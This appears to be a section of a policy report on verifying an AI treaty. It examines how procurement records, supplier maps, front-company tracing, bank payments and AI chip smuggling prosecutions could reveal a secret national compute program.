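Some later records come closer to proving a purchase. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers* reports Reuters' finding that four universities bought servers with restricted Nvidia chips. One of them, the Harbin Institute of Technology, bought a system with eight A100s in July 2025. WireScreen found that Tsinghua University awarded contracts for A100s and H100s between November 2025 and May 2026.

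These purchases are tiny compared with the program. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026 and found 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million. Buyers often included the chips in large contracts for many products. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought about 280,000 chips into China in 2025. The 56 chips are 0.04 percent of the average half-year total of 140,000. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named, and it thinks its figures almost certainly understate the trade. Even so, the comparison suggests that tenders reveal very little of the total and that most large buyers do not publish them.

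Searching procurement records also takes a lot of reading. For an investigation with the New York Times, C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents to find restricted chips and the servers that might contain them.

### Mapping owners and suppliers

*China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by Strider and SCSP, started with data centers instead of chips. Strider is a company that sells intelligence of this kind, and SCSP is a nonprofit that promotes American competitiveness in AI. They searched public sources for the Chinese terms for AI computing centers and supercomputing centers, and found 207 sites that belonged to Chinese organizations. Of these, 106 were at least partly in operation and 101 had only been announced.

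The researchers recorded each site's owner, operator and AI technology suppliers, which gave them a list of 318 organizations: 228 companies, 77 government bodies and 13 universities or research institutes. Adding the companies' direct parents brought the total to 856, of which 88 had ties to the armed forces, the arms industry or organizations under American restrictions. A tie could be as slight as registering as a military supplier, so it is weak evidence of what happens at a particular site. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* identifies 23 official Nvidia partners that won bids to supply institutions blacklisted for military ties, but the records do not show that every deal included Nvidia products.

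An official count gives a rough idea of how complete the map is. According to an analyst at a government-affiliated institute, China had completed or begun more than 250 AI computing centers by the first half of 2024. Strider and SCSP included sites announced up to March 2025 and still found only 207, at most 83 percent of that figure. The two counts may use different definitions of a data center. But if a careful search of public sources misses one in six openly built sites, it would surely miss a larger share of hidden ones.

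The known sites are also much smaller than the program would be. Strider and SCSP found capacity figures for about 170 of them, which add up to roughly 750,000 H100s if the figures refer to 16-bit arithmetic. That is an average of 4,400 per site, including planned capacity. A site with 100,000 H100s would be more than twenty times the average and would stand out on the map if it had been announced. But Strider and SCSP included only sites that were already public, so the map would miss an unannounced one.

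### If a secret program publishes nothing and buys at home

These studies largely found buyers who were not trying very hard to hide. A secret program could order directly from a few trusted suppliers and publish no tenders. The tender studies show that Chinese institutions are surprisingly open about some sensitive purchases, but they cannot show how often a purchase goes unpublished. An agency that searched tenders for the program and found nothing would therefore have learned very little.

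The program's contractors are harder to keep quiet because many of them would not know there was anything to hide. A builder who thinks it is working on an ordinary data center may advertise for subcontractors, and a cooling company may tell its shareholders about a $200 million sale. The state can forbid this, but doing so would reveal that the project was special. The more contractors it keeps the secret from, the more ordinary business records it has to accept. Those records would describe a normal-looking data center, so they would be useful mainly to someone who could compare them with a list of declared sites.

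Buying at home is a stronger defense, at least for China. China can make its own transformers, switchgear, chillers, liquid cooling and most of its optical links, and the suppliers' private records would stay under Chinese law. Foreigners could still observe purchases of a few components, chiefly advanced memory, hard disks and some of the chips in optical links. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that three companies make all high-bandwidth memory. Watching what those companies sell would probably reveal more about a Chinese program than watching the world's chiller manufacturers.

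A domestic site may also depend on foreign software. Strider and SCSP found that the Chengdu Intelligent Computing Center, which promotes its use of Chinese computing hardware, was using 49 foreign software applications in 2023, 22 of them American, and only 11 Chinese ones. If a program needs a license or regular updates, the vendor may have a record of the customer, but a secret site could do without many of these programs or use free alternatives.

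The United States would find it harder than China to buy everything at home. It designs the leading AI chips but has most of them made in Taiwan, and it imports most of its large power transformers. Innolight, a Chinese company, is one of the main suppliers of optical links to American data centers. An American program that bought through normal channels could therefore leave sales records in China, whereas a Chinese program might leave almost none in the United States. A country with no chip or power equipment industry would have to import nearly everything, so foreign suppliers would hold records of almost every major purchase except land and construction.

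## How do investigators trace payments and front companies?

Investigators trace a front company by comparing different organizations' records of the same purchase. Each record can look ordinary by itself, but investigators become suspicious when the records contradict each other or when one contains a name they already know.

The following case is invented, but the kinds of records and the rules about them are real. Suppose an AI treaty is in force and American investigators suspect China of breaking it. Orvane Data, a cloud company in Malaysia, orders 250 servers with eight H100s each from a server maker in Taiwan. At $280,000 a server, the order is worth $70 million. A program with 100,000 H100s would need 50 orders of this size.

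### The order

The earliest evidence is in the server maker's sales file, which contains the contract, the delivery address, the serial numbers and a certificate in which Orvane names the user of the servers. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, can ask for this file, and a company that depends on American chips has good reason to hand it over.

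BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives sellers 11 warning signs that a customer may be passing AI chips to a forbidden buyer. Orvane shows four of them. It bought no advanced AI chips before October 2022, when the American restrictions began. It has almost no online presence, it wants the servers delivered to a freight company, and it cannot confirm that its data center has the power and cooling to run them.

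The lack of earlier purchases is weak evidence, because it is true of every AI company founded in the past four years. The missing power and cooling are stronger evidence, because the servers are useless without them. BIS also wants extra scrutiny for data centers of 10 MW or more. Orvane's 2,000 chips need about 3 MW at Epoch AI's figure of 1,472 watts per chip, and reaching the threshold would take nearly 6,800 chips. Satellite detection also works mostly above 10 MW, so both methods are weakest for sites below that size.

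This first link fails if the seller asks no questions. The certificate contains only Orvane's own statements, and a seller who challenges them may lose a $70 million sale. BIS recommends a visit to the data center or an outside audit but requires neither. In this case, a compliance officer reports the order to BIS, but only after the servers have left Taiwan.

### The company register

Investigators next look up Orvane in Malaysia's company register, which anyone can search for a fee. Orvane is 14 months old. Its only director works for a firm that sets up companies for clients, and Orvane's address is that firm's office. Its sole shareholder is Teldrick Holdings, a company in Hong Kong.

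Investigators then search other registers for the same director, address and telephone number, using commercial databases that combine records from many countries. The telephone number also belongs to a trading company that once won a published contract to supply computer parts to a Chinese research institute.

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury office that receives banks' suspicious activity reports, uses connections like these on a large scale. FinCEN's *Iranian Shadow Banking* (2025) identifies likely shell companies by their recent incorporation, lack of online presence and large payments with no clear purpose. It also uses addresses, trading partners or similar names to link them to Iranian companies already under US sanctions. Of the activity it found, 166 companies accounted for 95 percent. FinCEN could check companies against a large set of sanctioned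 names, which investigators of a new AI program would not have.

An address used by 2,000 companies is weak evidence that any two of them are connected. So is a shared professional director, who may sit on hundreds of boards. Names can also mislead. Screening software produces false matches because people have aliases and their names have several spellings, according to *Complex Proliferation Financing and Sanctions Evasion Schemes* (2025) by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. A private telephone number is better evidence than an address or a common name, but company registers often do not include one, and many do little to check the information companies submit.

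### Customs entries

Malaysian customs records confirm that the servers arrived, but investigators want to know whether they left again. The customs office can see every declaration, while foreign governments have to request these records or buy the limited data that some countries release. Public records of air cargo are especially sparse, and expensive servers often travel by air.

Malaysia agrees to help. Orvane has declared no exports, but the freight company at its delivery address sent a consignment of "computer parts" to China three weeks after the delivery. The consignment weighed about as much as 250 servers. This is suggestive, but the exporter wrote the description, and the customs code for servers covers ordinary machines as well as AI servers. Nobody recorded the serial numbers at the border, so the investigators cannot prove that the goods are the same.

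Shipping documents can also be false. FATF warns that front companies sometimes change the destination on transport documents after the goods have left, so the first customs entry names a company that never receives them. In a case FATF describes from the United Arab Emirates, a company applied for permits to export about $25,000 of inverters, electrical devices with possible nuclear uses. One document named the applicant as the shipper, but another listed the seller as a different company, which mainly traded in nuts. After inspecting the applicant's premises, officials concluded that the applicant was a front for a buyer in a high-risk country.

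The nuclear regulator noticed the contradiction because the company had to apply for a permit and the regulator compared the company's documents. A buyer who needs no permit may never have to submit two documents to the same office.

### The payment and the correspondent bank

Orvane paid in dollars. Neither Orvane nor the server maker is American, and neither of their banks is, but the payment still passed through New York. Dollar payments between banks normally settle in the United States, so most foreign banks that handle them keep accounts with banks there. The payment took four steps:

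1. Orvane told its bank in Malaysia to pay the server maker $70 million.
2. The Malaysian bank sent a payment message to its correspondent bank in New York.
3. The correspondent took the money from the Malaysian bank's dollar account and passed it to a second New York bank, where the server maker's Taiwanese bank has an account.
4. The second New York bank credited the Taiwanese bank, which credited the server maker.

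Both New York banks are subject to American law and keep the payment message, so investigators can subpoena it. The message names the payer, the recipient, their banks and the amount, and may include an invoice number. Investigators can also ask the correspondent bank for records of Orvane's other dollar payments, which turn out to be more useful. Two days before Orvane paid for the servers, it received $71 million from Teldrick, its owner in Hong Kong. Orvane has no other income on that scale, so someone else is paying for the servers.

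FinCEN's study of Iran is the best public evidence that records of dollar payments can expose a state's hidden buying network. It linked 2,027 transactions in 2024, worth about $9 billion, to possible Iranian sanctions evasion. Companies that may have been buying restricted technology for Iran accounted for $413 million of this. A likely shell company in Hong Kong sent about $60 million, close to the size of Orvane's order, to eight such companies in Oman and Qatar over five months.

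The servers for a program with 100,000 H100-equivalents would cost $3.5 billion, more than eight times the $413 million, but they would not be proportionally easier to find. American banks have watched for Iranian business for decades, and almost any Iranian link is a reason for concern. A cloud company paying a server maker, by contrast, is ordinary trade in a market where Nvidia alone sells more than $100 billion of hardware a year. FinCEN also cannot measure what it missed, because it left out transactions below $500,000 and its data cover only activity that banks noticed and reported.

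The correspondent bank sees even less than FinCEN. Its customer is the Malaysian bank, so it may know nothing about Orvane beyond the name in the message. It can see that money moved, but not what goods the money bought or where they went.

### When does a bank have to report?

An American bank must file a suspicious activity report if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction involves criminal money, has no apparent lawful purpose or helps someone commit a crime. The joint notice *FinCEN and the U.S. Department of Commerce’s Bureau of Industry and Security* (2023) explains that these crimes include evading export controls. The bank must keep the report and its supporting documents for five years and give them to FinCEN, the police or its regulator on request. It must not tell the customer that the report exists.

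FinCEN and BIS also ask banks to label these reports with search terms, which lets investigators search for a term instead of reading every report. For exports to Russia, the subject of alerts in June 2022 and May 2023, banks write "FIN-2022-RUSSIABIS". A November 2023 notice added "FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT" for the rest of the world. The notice lists AI chips and supercomputer hardware among the goods to watch. Its warning signs include a customer who pays far above the market price and a payment that suddenly comes through a different country.

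Matthew Axelrod, then BIS's head of export enforcement, expected the new term to lead to more investigations and more additions to the Entity List, the American export blacklist (Export Compliance Daily, *New Joint Alert With FinCEN Will Result in More Export Enforcement Leads*, 2023). Banks have nevertheless used the Russian term more often. FATF attributes this to the broader restrictions on Russia, which make suspicious payments easier to recognize. Suspicious payments for AI chips are harder to recognize because most customers may buy the chips legally. An AI treaty could make this even harder if it allowed companies to buy chips and limited only how many they kept in one place.

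BIS's *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Guidance to Financial Institutions* (2024) describes a stronger duty than reporting. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone, including a foreign bank, to finance goods covered by American export controls if they know that a violation has happened or is about to happen. Knowing includes being aware that a violation is highly probable and deliberately ignoring the facts. BIS accepts that banks cannot examine every payment before it goes through. It asks them to look for warning signs afterward and to refuse further business with a customer whose explanation does not satisfy them. It recommends immediate checks only against certain blacklists, and only on payments likely to involve exports.

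Orvane isn't on any blacklist, so its payment goes through. If its bank files a report, it will probably do so weeks later, too late to stop the servers. The report could still help treaty verifiers find a hidden site before it produces anything, since that would take a year or more.

It is less certain that such a report would start the investigation. FATF says that bank reports helped start a French case, but the banks filed them after the authorities had issued a warning naming the people and companies involved. In a Canadian case, the police already suspected an electronics company of shipping restricted circuits. The country's financial intelligence agency then searched its reports and gave the police new suspects. Both cases suggest that financial intelligence is more useful for building on existing suspicions than for raising new ones.

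Outside the United States, banks have a weaker duty to look for such payments. FATF's Recommendation 7 requires countries to freeze the assets of people and organizations that the United Nations has sanctioned over nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It does not cover American export controls, and FATF's definition of proliferation does not include AI. By April 2025, only 13 percent of the 194 assessed members fully complied with even this narrow recommendation, and only 16 percent were highly or substantially effective in practice. Nearly a third of countries did not report using suspicious activity reports to detect this kind of financing. Given this record, the drafters of an AI treaty could not assume that banks would look for payments for chips.

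Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) describes American rule changes proposed in April and July 2026 that would have banks concentrate on higher-risk customers. The Federal Reserve's version would have supervisors focus on "significant or systemic" failures instead of isolated ones. These changes could give investigators fewer pointless reports to read, but they could also lead banks to overlook a single odd order for servers, unless the government made AI chips a priority. FinCEN has also withdrawn a six-year-old plan to lower the threshold for recording cross-border transfers, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. The withdrawal makes little difference here, because payments for thousands of AI chips are far above any such threshold.

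### The beneficial owner

The investigators now need to know who controls Teldrick. Hong Kong's public register lists its directors and shareholders, but the main shareholder is another company. Hong Kong companies must also keep a record of the people who ultimately control them. Only law enforcement officers may inspect that record, so American investigators would have to ask the Hong Kong authorities for it. Those authorities answer to Beijing, so the request would probably fail in a case against China.

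The United States has given up most of its own register of company owners. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to make companies tell the government who owns them, but in March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States. U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for Millions of Small Business* (2026) announced in August that the exemption was permanent and that FinCEN would delete the information it already held on Americans. The register now covers about 28,000 foreign companies, while the original rule was expected to cover 32 million companies in total, according to Davis Polk's *FinCEN eliminates beneficial ownership reporting requirements for U.S. companies and persons*.

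The Treasury argues that the change spares small businesses a burden without harming national security. Twenty states and the District of Columbia disagree, and sued in October 2026 to restore the rule and stop the data from being deleted. The deadline for deleting it is February 2027, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026). The exemption remains in force during the lawsuit, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*.

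If Orvane were an American company, investigators could therefore no longer look up its owner in the federal database. They could still ask its bank, because a separate 2016 rule requires banks to identify the owners of their business customers. FinCEN has to revise that rule too, and Davis Polk considers its future uncertain. For now, losing the database slows investigators more than it stops them, at least when they know which bank to ask.

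Even a perfect ownership register may not reveal that the real customer is a state. Suppose that Hong Kong did cooperate and that Teldrick's owner turned out to be a Chinese businessman. He might really own the company and still be buying chips because an official told him to. Investigators would learn more by finding out where Teldrick got its $71 million. Its bank's records show that the money came from a construction company on the mainland, but that company's accounts are with Chinese banks, so investigators can't trace the money any further.

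By this point, the investigators have good evidence that someone in China used a front company to buy 2,000 AI chips. They do not know who has the chips or where they are. A university or an ordinary cloud company could be using them, and [smuggling cases](#) show that both are plausible buyers.

One traced order is more valuable if it belongs to a large program. Investigators had to connect six things: the order, the register, the telephone number, the customs entries, the payment and the owner. If each connection had an even chance of working, they would trace a given order all the way to its owner only once in 64 attempts. With 50 orders, the chance of tracing at least one would be:

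1 − (63/64)⁵⁰ = about 54 percent.

This assumes that each order escapes detection independently of the others, which is unlikely. If every order used the same well-protected bank, investigators might trace none of them. But once they had traced one, they could search for other companies with the same owner, bank or telephone number, which would make the remaining 49 easier to find.

### Payments outside the dollar system

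American investigators could see so much of Orvane's business because it paid in dollars. This table compares that with two other ways of paying.

| Payment | Who handles it | What American investigators can see |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars, between countries | Both companies' banks and usually a bank in New York | The payment message and any suspicious activity report |
| Yuan, between countries, through China's payment system | Both companies' banks and the system's operator in Shanghai | Very little, unless the other country shares its bank's records |
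| Any payment within China | Chinese banks and the central bank | Nothing, without an informant or intercepted messages |

China opened its own network for international payments in yuan, the Cross-Border Interbank Payment System, in 2015. Payments through it do not need a correspondent bank in New York, so no American bank would hold the payment message or report it. If the Taiwanese server maker accepted yuan, its bank in Taiwan would still have a record of who had paid, and Taiwan might share it. Investigators would need help from each seller's government instead of getting most of the records from a few banks in New York.

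When both parties to a payment use banks inside China, foreign investigators can't see either end of it. A program would make nearly all its payments for staff and for Chinese chips, transformers and cooling equipment this way. Chinese banks file suspicious activity reports, but they send them to the Chinese authorities.

How much financial evidence reaches other countries depends on where the chips come from. If China bought its servers abroad, foreign banks could have records of more than two-thirds of the construction budget.

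### Could software connect the records?

In the Orvane case, investigators searched each source separately. The forum post *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* proposes a system that would look for connections between sources automatically. A new company, an unusual import of servers and a request for a large grid connection might each seem harmless. If the software linked all three to the same group of people, an analyst would have a reason to look closer.

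Despite its name, the proposed system would contain no banking data, because the author wants to use only open sources. It might find the telephone number that Orvane shares with a Chinese supplier, and perhaps some of the customs entries. It would miss the server maker's sales file, the payment message and the $71 million from Teldrick. FATF reports that some governments already combine bank, customs and intelligence records to find hidden networks. A government version could include those records and would be much stronger, but outside researchers could not run it or check its results.

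The open sources also cover some countries far better than others. Every database the post suggests for electricity and water use is American, as is its only source of building permits. For public tenders, it names one European and one American website. A system built from this list would be better at finding an undeclared data center in Virginia than one in Inner Mongolia. Chinese tenders and company records could fill part of the gap, but there may be no public substitute for detailed data on a Chinese site's electricity use.

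The proposal's author admits it is an untested sketch and suggests starting with a small version. Investigators could test the software by loading only records from before a known smuggling network became public, then checking how highly it ranked the companies involved. If those companies ranked among thousands of innocent importers, investigators would still need a tip to know where to start.

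## What have the AI chip smuggling cases shown?

Payment records have helped American prosecutors build cases against people accused of sending AI chips to China, but little public evidence suggests that a payment led investigators to any of them. In the case where the start of the investigation is best documented, the earliest known step was the seizure of a shipment with false paperwork. Where the dates are public, charges or guilty pleas came at least a year after the scheme began.

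Faisal (2026), in *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, counts eleven people charged between November 2025 and October 2026. The total comes from adding four figures:

$3.89 million (Tampa) + $160 million (Houston) + $510 million (Supermicro) + $300 million (Earthmade) = $974 million.

These figures measure different things. The $3.89 million is what the Tampa group received from China, not the value of its chips. The $160 million includes chips that never left the United States, and the $510 million covers about three weeks of a scheme that allegedly bought $2.5 billion of servers.

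The table adds a fifth case, from March 2026, in which three people allegedly tried to buy servers for China through Thailand. The figure for that order's value comes from the House Select Committee on the CCP, which studies competition with China.

| Case | Charges made public | Goods | Buying companies | Payments | Time from start to charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampa | November 2025 | 400 A100s exported; ten H100 supercomputers and 50 H200s stopped | Janford Realtor, Florida | $3.89 million in wires from China | 26 months |
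| Houston | December 2025 | More than 7,000 H100s and H200s, worth $160 million | Hao Global, Texas | Over $50 million in wires from China | 12 months to the first guilty plea |
| Supermicro | March and December 2026 | $2.5 billion of servers bought, at least $510 million of them sent to China | An unnamed company in Southeast Asia; companies controlled by Shuwei Shao | Shao allegedly financed purchases | 15 to 29 months |
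| Thai order | March 2026 | 750 servers worth $170 million, ordered but apparently not delivered | Thai front companies | Unknown | Unknown |
| Earthmade | October 2026 | $300 million of servers | Earthmade Computer, Los Angeles | $176 million in wires | Unknown |

By Faisal's count, two of the eleven people have pleaded guilty: Alan Hao Hsu, who ran Hao Global, and Willy Sun, a broker in the Supermicro case. The rest of the table is mostly prosecutors' allegations.

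### Front companies in Florida and Texas

Despite its name, Janford Realtor never took part in a real estate deal, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens And Chinese Nationals Arrested For Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Fortune (2025) reports that, according to the indictment, the people behind the company found customers in China, then ordered chips through Janford and another American company. The chips traveled through Malaysia and Thailand.

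Two Chinese companies sent money to Janford, a real estate company, and to an Alabama electronics company that allegedly supplied the chips, according to *Tech company CTO and others indicted for exporting Nvidia chips to China*. A real estate company that takes money from China and spends it on AI chips ought to look odd to a bank. It is not publicly known whether any bank reported the payments.

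Hsu's business in Texas was much larger. Chinese companies sent him leads and money, some of it through shell companies, and he claimed to be reselling the chips to customers in the United States, Malaysia and Thailand. CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* reports that he received payments through bank accounts in Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore. The Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* traces more than $50 million of the money to China. Investigators were therefore able to follow payments through several countries, at least once they knew whose accounts to examine.

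A bank watching for inflated prices would not have detected Hsu. Dividing $160 million by 7,000 chips gives about $23,000 each, within the normal range for an H100 or H200 in 2025.

Prosecutors charged two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, in connection with the Houston investigation. Gong's workers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", and prepared the chips for export as generic computer parts. Yuan allegedly helped organize inspections of the relabeled chips for a logistics company in Hong Kong and discussed what false story might persuade the authorities to release a detained shipment.

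### Supermicro and Megaspeed

The largest case involves people inside the supplier, the American server maker Supermicro. Wally Liaw was a co-founder and board member, and Steven Chang managed the Taiwan office. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, they told executives of a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for its own use. A logistics company then repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Liaw, Chang and the buyer's executives allegedly prepared false records so that Supermicro would approve the sales.

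The cases suggest that on-site inspections can fail to detect smuggling. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that Supermicro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers at the buyer's premises in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that the team saw dummies and that the real servers were already in China. In December 2025, the day before a Commerce Department inspection, a surveillance camera recorded Sun and others using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers.

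At H100 prices, 2,107 servers would cost about $590 million and need about 25 MW to run. A company that left so much equipment in a warehouse would be losing money every day, so the storage was itself suspicious. Treaty inspectors would face the same problem if they only counted machines, so they would need to switch some on or compare the number of servers with the site's electricity use.

In December 2026, prosecutors added Shuwei Shao, a Chinese executive, to the case. The new indictment concerns servers for the Singapore-based cloud company Megaspeed and its customers, according to the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Shao allegedly paid for servers on Megaspeed's behalf, helped arrange their shipment to China, and placed orders through his own companies to hide who wanted the servers. Scribner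 (2026) reports in *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* that one recipient was a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military.

The Associated Press's *Chinese CEO Working on Behalf of Megaspeed Diverted Nvidia Chips to China* (2026) calls this the Trump administration's most definitive allegation yet that Megaspeed facilitated smuggling. Megaspeed is not a defendant. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, while Chang and Shao are fugitives.

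If the allegation is true, a seller who looked only at Shao's companies would have learned nothing about Megaspeed or the customers in China. The source of the money would have been a much better clue, as it was with the invented company Orvane. But how investigators learned that Shao had financed the orders is not public. Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, according to Freifeld (2026), in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea agreement requires him to give prosecutors information if they ask. The new charges came two months later, so he may have helped, although the timing could be a coincidence.

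### What led investigators to the smugglers?

The earliest known step in the Houston case came in February 2025, when BIS investigators in Atlanta seized a shipment of circuit boards for AI chips because the paperwork described it incorrectly. Federal agents visited a New Jersey warehouse that Gong's company managed, where an undercover agent watched workers change the labels. One worker told investigators that the instructions came through an encrypted group chat and the pay was in cash.

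The investigation may have begun before the seizure, if a tip or a bank report led BIS to check that shipment. But in the public account it begins with the goods, and the $50 million in wire transfers helps to show who was behind them.

Investigators have not explained how they found the group in the Tampa case. They stopped its last two exports, so they knew about it before those chips could leave the country. The indictment includes money laundering charges based on the wire transfers, so the payments were useful as evidence, and they could also have been the first clue.

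The Supermicro investigation probably did not start with the Commerce Department's inspection. On December 8, 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche said it had been going on for more than a year, so it began before the mid-December 2025 inspection. Supermicro's compliance team is not an obvious source either, since it had apparently been looking at dummies. The company said it learned of the indictment on the day the court unsealed it, according to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*. Someone at Supermicro may still have spoken to investigators earlier.

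The first clue is also unknown in the Earthmade and Thai cases. In the Thai case, the California hardware company that the buyers approached is a plausible source, because the buyers apparently never received the servers. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes the buyers as having "sought" the chips.

An earlier case is the best example of a payment that could have started an investigation. In August 2025, prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals in Los Angeles over at least 21 shipments their company, ALX Solutions, sent through Singapore and Malaysia. According to the House committee, the money came from companies in Hong Kong and China, not from the customers named as the chips' users. Anyone who saw both the invoice and the payment could have noticed that the payer was not the named customer.

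The public record understates the role of banks and informants in finding smugglers. American banks are not allowed to disclose their suspicious activity reports, and prosecutors often protect informants. Court filings are much more likely to mention a seizure or an inspection. The cases give no good evidence that financial leads help investigators find smugglers, but because of these gaps, they don't show that such leads never help.

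FinCEN, which receives the banks' reports, could settle the question by checking whether any bank had reported Janford, Hao Global or Shao's companies before investigators first took an interest in them. Even a count without names would show whether the banks had filed reports before that point, after it or not at all.

Journalists and technical researchers made some of the most important discoveries outside the courts. In December 2025, The Information reported that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was using several thousand Nvidia Blackwell chips that the United States had barred from export to China. A senior American official confirmed this to Reuters in February 2026 and said the chips were probably in Inner Mongolia.

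### How late did the charges come?

The time between the first purchase and the charges is hard to measure because prosecutors often date the conspiracy rather than the purchases. In Tampa, the alleged conspiracy began in September 2023, 26 months before the charges, but the first exports were in late 2024 or January 2025. In the Supermicro case, China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) puts the start around October 2023, while Freifeld puts it around 2024. The Justice Department dates the purchases to 2024 and 2025.

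The $510 million of servers that allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 would amount to about 14,600 H100-equivalents at $35,000 each. At that rate, a secret program could import 100,000 H100-equivalents in about five months. Prosecutors took at least a year to bring charges in every case with known dates, so they would probably charge the program's suppliers only after the last delivery.

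However, investigators usually know about a scheme well before they charge anyone. The Atlanta seizure came only about four months after Hsu's exports began and eight months before he pleaded guilty. Criminal investigators have to gather enough evidence to convict, and they may keep quiet while they do. A government checking compliance with a treaty could ask questions as soon as it had a reasonable suspicion, perhaps before a hidden site had produced a new model.

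The House committee calls enforcement "largely reactive", because investigators often start only after someone has rerouted or relabeled the goods. This fits the cases fairly well, although the stopped exports in Tampa are a partial exception.

### How much smuggling goes unprosecuted?

The five cases probably cover only a small share of the smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, which would cost $23.1 billion at $35,000 each. The $974 million in Faisal's four cases is about 4 percent of that.

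The share depends heavily on whether the rest of the $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers reached China. If they all did, the total for the four cases rises from $974 million to $2.96 billion.

| H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025 | Value at $35,000 each | Share if the cases cover $974 million | Share if they cover $2.96 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 (low estimate) | $10.2 billion | 10% | 29% |
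| 660,000 (median) | $23.1 billion | 4% | 13% |
| 1.6 million (high estimate) | $56 billion | 2% | 5% |

A range from 2 to 29 percent is too wide to use as a detection rate. Removing a single investigation, the Supermicro case, would also cut the middle estimate from 4 percent to 2 percent.

Several other things could change the share. Some newer chips cost less per H100-equivalent, so a dollar value can understate how much computing power the smugglers moved. Some of the Earthmade servers may have left in 2026, after the period Epoch AI's estimate covers. More charges are likely for chips smuggled in 2025, since cases take one to two years or more to reach court.

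The estimate of total smuggling also depends partly on the prosecutions, because some of the evidence behind it comes from indictments and press reports. Networks that nobody has noticed add little to the estimate, so the true share caught is probably lower than the calculated one, though nobody can say by how much.

The calculation leaves out prosecutions in other countries. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China. Singapore's police arrested nine people in February 2025 over servers from Dell and Supermicro, and prosecutors charged three of them. The 74 servers in the Taiwanese case would add only about 1,500 H100-equivalents, but the cases show that other countries hold some of the evidence.

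If only a small share of smuggled chips is caught, that may be partly due to a lack of effort. Caleb Withers, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, described "chronic underresourcing" at BIS in a report that CyberScoop cites. Withers notes that a single shipment of advanced chips cost more than the agency's yearly enforcement budget. Governments that had signed an AI treaty might spend much more on enforcement and catch a larger share with the same methods.

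### Huawei's order through Sophgo

The House committee's most striking example of a hidden customer involved chiplets, the pieces of silicon that a company combines to make a complete chip, rather than smuggled finished chips. TSMC could not make AI chips for Huawei because of a strict American export ban in place since 2020. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, ordered nearly three million chiplets from TSMC as if they were for its own products, but they went to Huawei for its Ascend AI processors.

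Sophgo had a real chip design business, so it is better described as a front company than as a shell company, the heading under which the committee discusses the case. The business made the order more believable, because Sophgo plausibly needed chips and could pay for them.

Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two such chiplets, so three million would be enough for 1.5 million processors if none were defective. Using the earlier figure of about 300 H100-equivalents for a CloudMatrix system with 384 of these processors, 1.5 million would provide nearly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. This is almost twice the median estimate for all smuggling through 2025 and about twelve times the program with 100,000 H100-equivalents.

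Researchers discovered the deception in October 2024, when they found a TSMC chiplet inside one of Huawei's processors. TSMC already had the orders, designs and payments, but these records had not led it to stop production. This is strong evidence that a supplier's records are of little use unless somebody asks whether the customer really needs what it is buying. It doesn't show that financial intelligence failed, because no outside agency seems to have been checking the records for a hidden customer.

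The committee wants Congress to pass the STOP Shells Act, which would extend export controls to companies that are majority-owned by a blacklisted company. This would help with subsidiaries whose owners are known, but it would not apply to an independent company that agreed to buy on someone else's behalf. The committee also wants to close exceptions in a January 2025 rule that requires chip manufacturers to check their customers. Closing them would address orders like Sophgo's more directly.

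### Would the same methods catch a state?

The cases show that investigators can connect records across several countries when they have a reason to look. In the Houston case, they traced money from China through accounts in Southeast Asia to Texas. In the Supermicro case, they reconstructed a route from the United States to China through Taiwan and another Asian country. A state that bought American chips through commercial brokers would run some of the same risks, including careless messages and a broker who pleads guilty.

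Prosecutors have had the most success against people in the United States, where Hsu, Gong and all four Tampa defendants lived. Chang and Shao, who allegedly helped to run the largest scheme from abroad, have not appeared in court. In the four main cases, prosecutors have not charged the Chinese companies that ended up with the chips. For a treaty, identifying the final user would matter more than convicting a broker.

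Most of the accused also seem to have acted for profit. A state would care less about profit, so it could use fewer intermediaries, pay them better and wait longer between purchases. It might still choose an ordinary smuggler for convenience, particularly if it needed only a few thousand chips.

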